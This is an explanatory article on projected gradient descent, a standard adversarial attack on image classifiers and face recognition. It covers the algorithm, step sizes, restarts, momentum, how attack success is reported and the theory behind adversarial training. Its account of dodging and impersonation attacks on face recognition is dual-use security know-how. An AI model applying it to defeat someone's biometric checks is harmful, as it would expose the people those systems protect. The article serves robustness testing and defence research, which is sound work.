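# Projected gradient descent as a baseline attack on image classifiers and face recognition

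## Image classifiers, face recognition and adversarial examples

Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters an image, usually by amounts too small to notice, so that a computer model misidentifies what the image shows. Researchers use it as the standard first test of image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and have also applied it to face recognition, where the categories are people. An *adversarial example* is an image deliberately altered to make a model misidentify it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such images.

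### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255, so each value is between 0 (dark) and 1 (fully bright).

A neural network passes these values through many layers of arithmetic and produces one score for each category. The scores, or *logits*, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The classifier's answer is the category with the highest probability. Suppose a model has only three categories, Ana, Ben and Carla, and a photograph of Ana produces the scores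 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the answer is Ana.

*Cross-entropy loss* measures the quality of that answer as the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, $L = -\ln p_y$, which is 0.41 for Ana's photograph. If a change to the photograph swapped the scores for Ana and Ben, the probability on Ana would fall to 0.245 and the loss would rise to 1.41. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over many labelled images, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of one image to raise its loss.

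An attacker who raises the loss makes an error likely but doesn't guarantee one. When the loss is below about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct label has more than half the probability, so the classifier must choose it. Above that, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other labels. For example, if the correct label, Ana, has a probability of 0.4 and two other labels have 0.3 each, the loss is 0.92 and the classifier still answers Ana.

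To decide which pixels to change and in which direction, the attacker uses the *gradient of the loss with respect to the input*. This is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises slightly while the others stay fixed. The attacker can therefore raise the loss by slightly brightening values with positive entries or darkening those with negative ones. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the whole list efficiently. The rates hold only close to the current image, so PGD takes small steps and recomputes them each time.

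*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that changes too faint to see can overturn a classifier's answer because their small effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the score rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With *n* = 150,528, *m* = 0.001 and ε = 0.03, this is about 4.5, more than enough to reorder the scores in the example above. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

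Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the full range. They argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

### Perturbations and budgets

The *perturbation* is the change the attacker adds to the original image. An attacker with no limits could paste in a photograph of somebody else, so a test must limit the perturbation's size, which can be measured with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

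The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank two changes to an image in opposite orders. Shifting every value of a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 12. Turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, but an ℓ2 norm of only 1.7. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one.

The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change a test permits. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Some papers keep the 0-to-255 scale and write ε = 8. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies a small budget on the grounds that a small enough change does not alter the true content of the image, so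 the model's answer should not change either.

With a budget in place, the attacker's task fits on one line. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a search for the permitted perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

PGD is a way of finding an approximate solution.

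### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the target model, including its weights, and computes gradients on it directly. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. This often works because models trained on similar tasks tend to make the same mistakes, but it is not guaranteed to. Transfer attacks are one kind of black-box attack. Another kind queries the target many times and estimates the gradient from its outputs.

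An attacker may have only partial knowledge of the target system. In *FACESEC*, a study of five face recognition models, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish an attacker who knows only the training data from one who knows only the network's architecture. Each attacker builds a substitute model from the known part and hopes that an attack on it will also work on the target.

White-box attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters, which designers do not usually publish, as Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) point out in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues defend the assumption by citing the cryptographers' rule that security should not depend on keeping a design secret. They also argue that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a less informed one, but not the reverse.

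### Closed-set and open-set face recognition

A *closed-set system* classifies a face as one of the people in its training data. It is an ordinary image classifier whose categories are people, so everything above applies to it unchanged. Tong and colleagues' closed-set models cover 100 people, with 150 training photographs of each.

That design doesn't work for a stranger, because the network has no score for anyone outside its list. An *open-set system* instead converts each face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Training places embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, even if nobody in them appeared in the training data, the system measures the distance between their embeddings and accepts the pair as a match if the distance is below a threshold.

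Researchers set the threshold in different ways. Tong and colleagues choose one that gives a false accept rate of 0.001. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) defines this rate as the share of different-person pairs that fall within the threshold, so a rate of 0.001 means that the system wrongly accepts 1 such pair in 1,000. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a larger set of tests on face recognition, instead uses the threshold that works best on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs. A stricter threshold reduces the distance an attacker must cover to escape recognition but increases the distance needed to pass as another person, so two studies can attack the same network with the same budget and report different success rates.

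Three models turn up again and again in this work:

- VGGFace, which Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Face Recognition*, introduced, is a single very deep network trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people.
- FaceNet, the Google model of Schroff and colleagues, learns a 128-number embedding from triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else.
- ArcFace, from Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, learns a 512-number embedding and adds a fixed angular margin during training, which forces photographs of the same person into a tighter cluster.

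All three reach about 99% accuracy or better on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Tong and colleagues attacked a public version of FaceNet trained on about half a million images, whereas Google trained the original on 100 to 200 million. Tong and colleagues also turned each open-set model into a closed-set one by adding a final layer with 100 outputs and training it further, so "ArcFace" in their results can mean either the open-set or the closed-set version.

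### Kinds of attack on a face

*Dodging* means making the system fail to recognise the attacker, while *impersonation* means making it mistake the attacker for a specific other person. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and work on general classifiers calls the two attacks untargeted and targeted. Against a closed-set system, a dodging attack raises the loss on the attacker's own name, and an impersonation attack lowers the loss on the victim's. An open-set system has no list of names to score, so the attack uses the distance between embeddings instead, moving the attacker's embedding away from that of their own stored photograph or towards that of the victim's. In a closed-set system with 100 people, dodging succeeds with any of 99 wrong answers and impersonation with only one, so impersonation is usually harder there.

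Attacks also differ in how close they come to the physical world. A *digital attack*, such as standard PGD, edits the image file, usually by changing every pixel slightly. A *physical attack* is a real object or light pattern that a camera photographs along with the face. A *physically realisable attack*, or wearable attack for short, falls between the two. It edits the file, but only within the outline of something a person could wear, such as an eyeglass frame.

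Tong and colleagues write the digital and wearable attacks as the same optimisation problem with different limits. Their PGD attack can change the whole image, but each value by at most 8/255. Their wearable attacks can change only a small region but can give it any colour (a limit of 255/255), so each type of attack allows some changes that the other does not.

An *individual attack* computes a separate perturbation for each image, while a *universal attack* looks for one perturbation that works on many. Tong and colleagues compute one perturbation for each batch of 5, 10 or 20 test photographs, so even in their most demanding setting it only has to work on 20 faces. Usage of these terms also varies. A table in Kilany and Mahfouz's survey lists PGD itself as universal, although ordinary PGD computes a new perturbation for every image.

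### Which images count as successes

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked images on which the attacker achieves their goal. It depends on how one treats images that the model got wrong before the attack.

Suppose a closed-set model correctly recognises 90 of 100 test photographs. A weak dodging attack reduces that number to 81, and a strong one reduces it to 9. Under both attacks, the model still misidentifies the 10 photographs it originally got wrong.

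| | Correct afterwards | Success rate over all 100 | Success rate over the 90 first recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 10% | 0% |
| Weak attack | 81 | 19% | 10% |
| Strong attack | 9 | 91% | 90% |

An attack's success rate over all images is 1 minus the model's accuracy under attack, which is known as *robust accuracy*. This rate includes images the model already misclassified, so leaving every image unchanged scores 10%. The strong attack's rate is about the same whether or not those mistakes are included, but including them almost doubles the weak attack's rate. In general, if the model's accuracy before the attack is *a* and the attack succeeds on a share *s* of the images the model first classified correctly, the rate over all images is $1 - a(1 - s)$.

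Both conventions are in use. The formal definition in Kilany and Mahfouz's survey requires the original image to be classified correctly. Tong and colleagues use 1 minus accuracy, and Yang and colleagues likewise count every pair of photographs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that papers differ and ask researchers to always report accuracy without an attack. Readers need that accuracy to convert one figure into the other.

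The difference is negligible for ordinary face models, with accuracies near 99%, but not for models that have undergone *adversarial training*. This means training a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Yang and colleagues report clean accuracies between 85.0% and 91.3% for their adversarially trained models, so these models misclassify roughly 9 to 15 pairs in every 100 even without an attack.

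The weakest attacks in *FACESEC* give a rough upper limit on how much the closed-set models' existing errors inflate the dodging rates. One sticker attack, computed without knowledge of the target, had a dodging success rate of 0.00 on a version of ArcFace, 0.01 on FaceNet and 0.05 on VGGFace. Unless the stickers corrected existing errors, those errors add a few percentage points at most. Impersonation rates can be inflated even less, because an unaltered photograph counts as a success only if the system already takes it for the chosen victim. In an open-set system with the threshold above, that should happen about once in 1,000 pairs.

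## How projected gradient descent builds an adversarial image

Projected gradient descent (PGD) builds an adversarial image in small steps because no formula gives the perturbation that raises a deep network's loss the most. The loss is almost linear in the pixel values near any one image, so the small change that raises it most is easy to approximate. PGD makes that change, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats.

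### The best direction for one step

Write *g* for the gradient of the loss at the current image and δ for a small change to that image. The straight-line estimate of the new loss, which mathematicians call the *linearised* loss, is

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,\,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose first that a step may change each value by at most α, which is an ℓ∞ limit. Each term of the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full α, and where $g_i$ is negative, to lower it by the full α. The best step is therefore

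$$\delta = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

where the sign function turns every positive entry into +1 and every negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros alone. The estimated rise in the loss is α times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Under an ℓ2 limit, the step as a whole may have a length of at most α, so a large change to one value leaves less length for the others. The sum is then largest when δ points in the same direction as *g* (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the best step is the gradient rescaled to length α:

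$$\delta = \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

If the gradient is (3, −4) and α = 1, the ℓ∞ step is (1, −1), with an estimated rise of 7 in the loss, and the ℓ2 step is (0.6, −0.8), with an estimated rise of 5. If the gradient were (0.01, −4), the ℓ∞ step would still be (1, −1), but the ℓ2 step would barely change the first value. This is why ℓ∞ attacks tend to spread faint changes over the whole image.

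Both rules discard the overall size of the gradient. This is convenient because the size varies a good deal from one step to the next, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) noticed in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. An attacker who added a fixed multiple of the raw gradient would take large steps at some images and negligible ones at others.

### From one step to many

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, spends the whole budget on a single ℓ∞ step:

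$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,\,y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient *g* written out. For logistic regression, a linear model with two categories, the FGSM perturbation is exactly the most damaging one within the budget. For a deep network it is an approximation based on the slope at the starting image, and it gets worse as the budget grows. It still gave one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range. Carlini and colleagues point out that Goodfellow and colleagues meant FGSM to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to be a strong test of robustness.

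*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measured the limits of single-step FGSM on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy of Google's Inception v3 classifier even with the smallest budgets, which started at ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. Larger budgets hardly lowered it further until ε passed 32, when the noise was beginning to ruin the picture for people too. The paper's alternative, the *basic iterative method*, applies the same formula many times with a small step α and clips the image after each step to keep it within the budget. It produced better adversarial images than FGSM for all budgets below 48.

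In 2017, Mądry and colleagues added a random start, so the attacker begins at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. They also recognised the procedure as projected gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function within limits. The attacker wants to increase the loss, which is equivalent to minimising its negative, hence "descent".

According to Carlini and colleagues, the basic iterative method and PGD are nearly identical apart from the random start, and usage has blurred even that distinction. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes PGD as starting from either the original image or a random point near it. PGD remains a common choice for testing new kinds of model. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used it in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open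 Foundation Models* to test LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, which answer questions about images.

Mądry and colleagues compared one-step and many-step attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The budget was 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The figures are the accuracies of one network design trained in two ways.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
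| None | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% |
| Small random change, then FGSM | 25.1% | 95.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% |

On the ordinary network, FGSM left about a third of the images correctly classified, and seven steps of PGD left about one in 25. The network in the second column classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, so a test with FGSM alone would have made it look almost immune, yet PGD fooled it every time. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow set of examples that a network can learn to recognise them.

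### The full algorithm

To run PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps *T* and a number of runs *R*, and then does the following for each image:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
2. Run the model forwards to get the loss, and backwards to get the gradient at the current image.
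3. Add α to every value whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract α from every value whose entry is negative.
4. Project: move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip any value outside the valid pixel range to the end of that range.
6. Check whether the model now misclassifies the image. If it doesn't, go back to step 2, up to *T* times in all.
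7. If all *T* steps fail, start again from a new random point, until there have been *R* runs.

As a formula, steps 2 to 5 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π stands for the projection, the move to the nearest permitted image. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can project each value by itself. Kurakin and colleagues write both limits in one line, for an original value $X$ and a proposed new value $X'$:

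$$\min\{255,\; X+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\varepsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

With ε = 8, a pixel value that started at 100 can rise no higher than 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection reduces the result from 109 to 108. A value that started at 3 can rise to 11 but can fall only to 0, the lowest possible pixel value.

An ℓ2 budget changes steps 3 and 4. In step 3, the attacker moves along the rescaled gradient. In step 4, the attacker scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that. Clipping to the valid range afterwards never moves a pixel value further from its original, so the image stays within the budget.

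### An example with two pixels

A loss that depends on only two pixel values is enough to show why small steps and restarts help. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes to the two values, each between −1 and 1, and let the loss, measured from its level at the original image, be

$$L = d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 - 2\,d_1 d_2$$

Raising either pixel alone helps the attacker, but the last term means that raising both together hurts. The gradient is $(1 - 2d_2,\; 0.5 - 2d_1)$, which equals (1, 0.5) at the original image. Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both values by the full budget and arrives at (1, 1), where the loss is −0.5 and the model is slightly more accurate than before the attack.

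PGD with a step of 0.4, starting from the original image, begins in the same direction but corrects itself:

| Step | Changes $(d_1, d_2)$ | Loss | Gradient there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.28 | (0.2, −0.3) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (1, −1.1) |
| 3 | (1, −0.4) | 1.6 | (1.8, −1.5) |
| 4 | (1, −0.8) | 2.2 | (2.6, −1.5) |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 2.5 | (3, −1.5) |

After the first step, the second entry of the gradient turns negative, so the attacker starts to lower the second pixel. At step 3 the first value would reach 1.2, but the projection returns it to 1. At step 5 the projection also stops the second value at −1. The gradient still points outwards from there, so further steps change nothing. The loss at this point is 2.5, the highest possible within the budget.

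A different starting point can lead to a worse result. From (−0.5, 0.8), where the gradient is (−0.6, 1.5), the attacker lowers the first value and raises the second, passes through (−0.9, 1) and stops at (−1, 1) with a loss of 1.5. Every small change from that corner lowers the loss, so extra steps will not help. If the model makes a mistake only when the loss rises by 2 or more, this run fails even though an adversarial example exists.

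Restarts address this. With very small steps, about 38% of starting points drawn uniformly from the permitted square lead to the worse corner. One run would therefore miss the best perturbation about 38% of the time, and five independent runs would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

A fixed step size can also trap the attack in a loop. From (0.1, 0.4), a step of 0.4 leads to (0.5, 0.8), where both entries of the gradient are negative, so the next step returns to (0.1, 0.4). The loss alternates between 0.22 and 0.10 until the attack ends. A step of 0.12 breaks the loop, but the attack then ends up at the worse corner. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that loops are common when PGD fails on real image classifiers, though they saw them only at the edge of the budget.

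### Choosing the step size

The step must be small enough that the gradient computed at its start is still fairly accurate at its end, and large enough that *T* steps can cover the permitted range. Multiplying the step size by *T* and dividing by the budget checks the second condition, because it gives the furthest any value can move, as a multiple of the budget.

A pixel value that starts at its original level must move ε to reach the limit. After a random start it may have to move 2ε, because it can start ε below its original level when the best value is ε above it. A later revision of Mądry and colleagues' paper allows for this by using 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 each. The total of 2.5ε also leaves some room for movement along the edge.

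Other choices vary enormously. The table includes the sample settings for the basic iterative method in *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks.

| Source | Budget | Step size | Steps | Furthest travel, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25 |
| *Torchattacks* | 4/255 | 1/255 | 4 | 1 |
| Dong and colleagues | ε | ε/*T* | *T* | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
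| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 |
| Doldo and colleagues | 4/255 or 8/255 | ε/4 | up to 1,000 | 250 |

When the steps add up to exactly one budget, a pixel reaches its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. If the gradient for a pixel has the opposite sign in one of the four *Torchattacks* steps, that pixel ends up only halfway to its limit. The MNIST setting is less restrictive than it appears, because nearly all MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white. Black pixels can only get brighter and white pixels can only get darker, which halves the distance they might have to travel.

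For tests with many steps, ε/4 is a reasonable default step size. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum (explained below), and ε/4 with momentum most often produced the lowest accuracy, though not for every model. *ME-Net* (2019) reports that, with 100 steps, smaller step sizes such as 2/255 made the attack stronger against two defences, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes tuning the step size separately for each budget. Croce and Hein let the algorithm adjust the step size as it runs.

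### Aiming at a chosen answer

So far the attacker has wanted any wrong answer, which for a face recognition system means dodging. Kurakin and colleagues found that on ImageNet this often leads to dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label in the loss with a chosen target label and moves downhill instead of uphill:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},\,y_{\text{target}})\big)\Big)$$

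A targeted attack succeeds only when the target becomes the model's top answer. The random start, projection and restarts are the same as in the untargeted attack. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class that the model rated least likely for the original image. This is about the hardest target to choose, but the attack still made the model misclassify most images with fairly small perturbation budgets.

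In face recognition, a targeted attack is a form of impersonation, with the victim's name as the target label. Against an open-set system, the attack minimizes the distance between the image's embedding and the victim's instead of a classification loss.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues changed how the attacker chooses the direction. Instead of following only the current gradient, the attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

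$$m_{t+1} = \mu\,m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t},\,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{t},\,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})$$

The total $m$ starts at zero. The attacker divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that every gradient is added to the total with equal weight. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and with μ = 0 the method reduces to the basic iterative one. Suppose μ = 1 and one pixel's entries in three successive gradients are, after normalization, in the proportions 5, 4 and −3. The running totals are then in the proportions 5, 9 and 6, so the attacker still brightens the pixel at the third step, where the basic method would darken it.

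Adding momentum made almost no difference in white-box attacks. Against Inception v3, Dong and colleagues' attack succeeded on 100.0% of images both with and without momentum, compared with 72.3% for FGSM. Momentum did help in transfer attacks. On Inception v4, a related network, the success rate was 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for the basic iterative method and 48.8% with momentum. Dong and colleagues argue that the basic method moves greedily to the nearest peak of the loss, and that such peaks tend to be specific to one model.

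*Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2018) builds in turn on FGSM, its iterative version and its momentum version to attack a face recognition system without access to its internals. For white-box tests, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the basic iterative method, PGD and the momentum method are too similar to give very different results, so running all three adds little to running one.

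### What the attack costs

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the model, about as much computation as training on that image once. FGSM needs one such pair of passes per image, and PGD with *T* steps and *R* runs needs up to *T* × *R*. Running PGD on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 20 steps and 10 runs per image, could take 2 million pairs of passes.

In practice, the attack fools an undefended model long before it reaches the maximum number of steps. Doldo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, and the median image needed only three steps. They note that three popular software libraries nevertheless run every step, because the libraries don't check whether the attack has already succeeded.

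Robust models take a lot of computation to test because the attack runs for its full number of steps on every image that resists it. Doldo and colleagues reduce this by stopping the attack as soon as it enters a loop. In plain PGD, the next image depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same loop forever, and stopping it doesn't change the result. Momentum removes this guarantee because the running total of past gradients may differ when the attack returns to an image. For one ImageNet model, stopping early reduced the work from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million and left the measured robust accuracy unchanged at 58.15%. Attacks on two CIFAR-100 models rarely entered loops, so stopping early reduced the work by less than 2%.

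### Reading "PGD-20 at 8/255"

A label like this means that the attacker took 20 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full pixel range. By convention, it also implies an ℓ∞ budget and a white-box attack that succeeds with any wrong answer. The label doesn't include the step size. Twenty steps of 2/255 are enough for a value to cross its permitted range and come back, but 20 steps of 0.4/255 add up to only 8/255, so a value that starts at the bottom of that range can get no further than the middle.

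The number of restarts is usually missing too, and it can change the result by several percentage points. Mądry and colleagues tested an MNIST model that they had trained on PGD examples, always with a budget of 0.3:

| Steps | Runs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

All four rows show PGD attacks on the same model, but the error rate in the last row is more than 1.5 times the rate in the first. The 20 runs of 40 steps caused more errors than a single run of 100 steps, but they took eight times as many steps in total.

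Restarts mattered more than extra steps for a CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered the model's accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%, but tested only a subset of 1,000 images, so part of the gap may be chance.

Researchers must also say how they combine the runs. Suppose one run fools the model on images A and B out of ten, and a second run fools it on B and C. Each run has a success rate of 20%, but an attacker who can try twice succeeds on three images, or 30%. *ME-Net* and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* use the stricter count, in which the model withstands the attack on an image only if every run fails. The latter also checks the image after every step, which can matter when a run ends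 up alternating between success and failure.

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to describe every setting of an attack. For PGD, another team would need to know:

- the norm, the budget and the pixel scale;
- the step size and the number of steps;
- whether the attack begins at the original image or at a random point, how many runs each image gets and how the runs are combined;
- the loss, and for a targeted attack, how the targets were chosen;
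- which model supplied the gradients;
- which images were attacked, and the model's accuracy on them beforehand.

Even a complete list doesn't show that the attacker took enough steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps doesn't raise the success rate. If it does, the researchers stopped the attack too early, and the accuracy they measured depends partly on when they stopped.

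## The case that PGD is a sufficient test of robustness

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a model that withstands a thorough PGD attack should withstand any gradient-based attack with the same budget. They considered other attacks unlikely to fool such a model often, since nearly all practical attacks rely on gradients or on something weaker.

### Attack and training as one problem

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

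$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights and 𝔼 for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted perturbation. Formulations of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

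The inner maximum is the highest loss that any attack within the budget can cause. The classifier must answer correctly when its loss on an image is below 0.69, so if the inner maximum for that image is below 0.69, no attack within the budget can succeed. But PGD gives only a lower bound on this maximum. The case for PGD as a sufficient test therefore depends on how close it comes to the true maximum, or at least to the highest loss that a real attacker could reach.

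Adversarial training follows the formula directly. For each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with the resulting adversarial examples, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image, so each update took about eight times as much computation as usual. They saw no need for restarts during training, since every image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

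### Danskin's theorem

There is a gap in this procedure. Once the weights change, a different perturbation may become the worst one, so an update that lowers the loss on today's adversarial example could raise the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, gives conditions under which this doesn't happen. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

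$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

The defender can then treat δ* as fixed when computing the gradient, and a small enough update lowers the worst-case loss.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Many contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks take up so little of the space that training should never land exactly on one. PGD also finds local maxima, which may not be the highest. They respond that the theorem still applies if the attacker is confined to a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least makes progress against that adversarial example. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the attack's solution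 is far from the best, and that in practice people usually stop the attack early.

Ties cause a further problem. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that the gradient at *any* maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, and Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample. A small case shows what goes wrong. Suppose a network has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and an attacker can choose between two perturbations, with losses

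$$L_A = 1 + w_1 + 2w_2, \qquad L_B = 1 + w_1 - 2w_2$$

When both weights are zero, perturbations A and B both give a loss of 1. If PGD returns A, a gradient descent step on the loss under A, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2). The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B rises to 1.3, so the network is worse against an attacker who can choose either perturbation. With a smaller step, the loss under B would still rise, but by less. Lowering $w_1$ alone would have reduced both losses. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the best direction depends on all the perturbations that maximise the loss, not just one.

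Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this correction. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training did early in training. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values between layers, and they say current theory can't explain why.

This weakens the theoretical case that adversarial training must produce robust models, but it does not count against PGD as a test, because testing does not change the model's weights. The claim about training therefore rests on experiments. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply and that the method works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation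 used in training.

### A hundred thousand starting points

The main evidence that PGD solves the attacker's problem well is a study of the loss surface. Earlier researchers had expected the inner maximisation to be intractable, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points for each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained against PGD.

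The PGD runs ended at maxima that were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The loss was noticeably lower halfway between two maxima than at either one, so they were separate peaks and not one broad plateau. But for each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers. These losses were much lower for the networks trained against PGD.

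Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much higher maxima than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but expected gradient methods to struggle to find them. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker can break it with a feasible amount of computation, even if unlimited computation could. Attackers who lack the model's gradients, such as those using transfer attacks, should do worse still.

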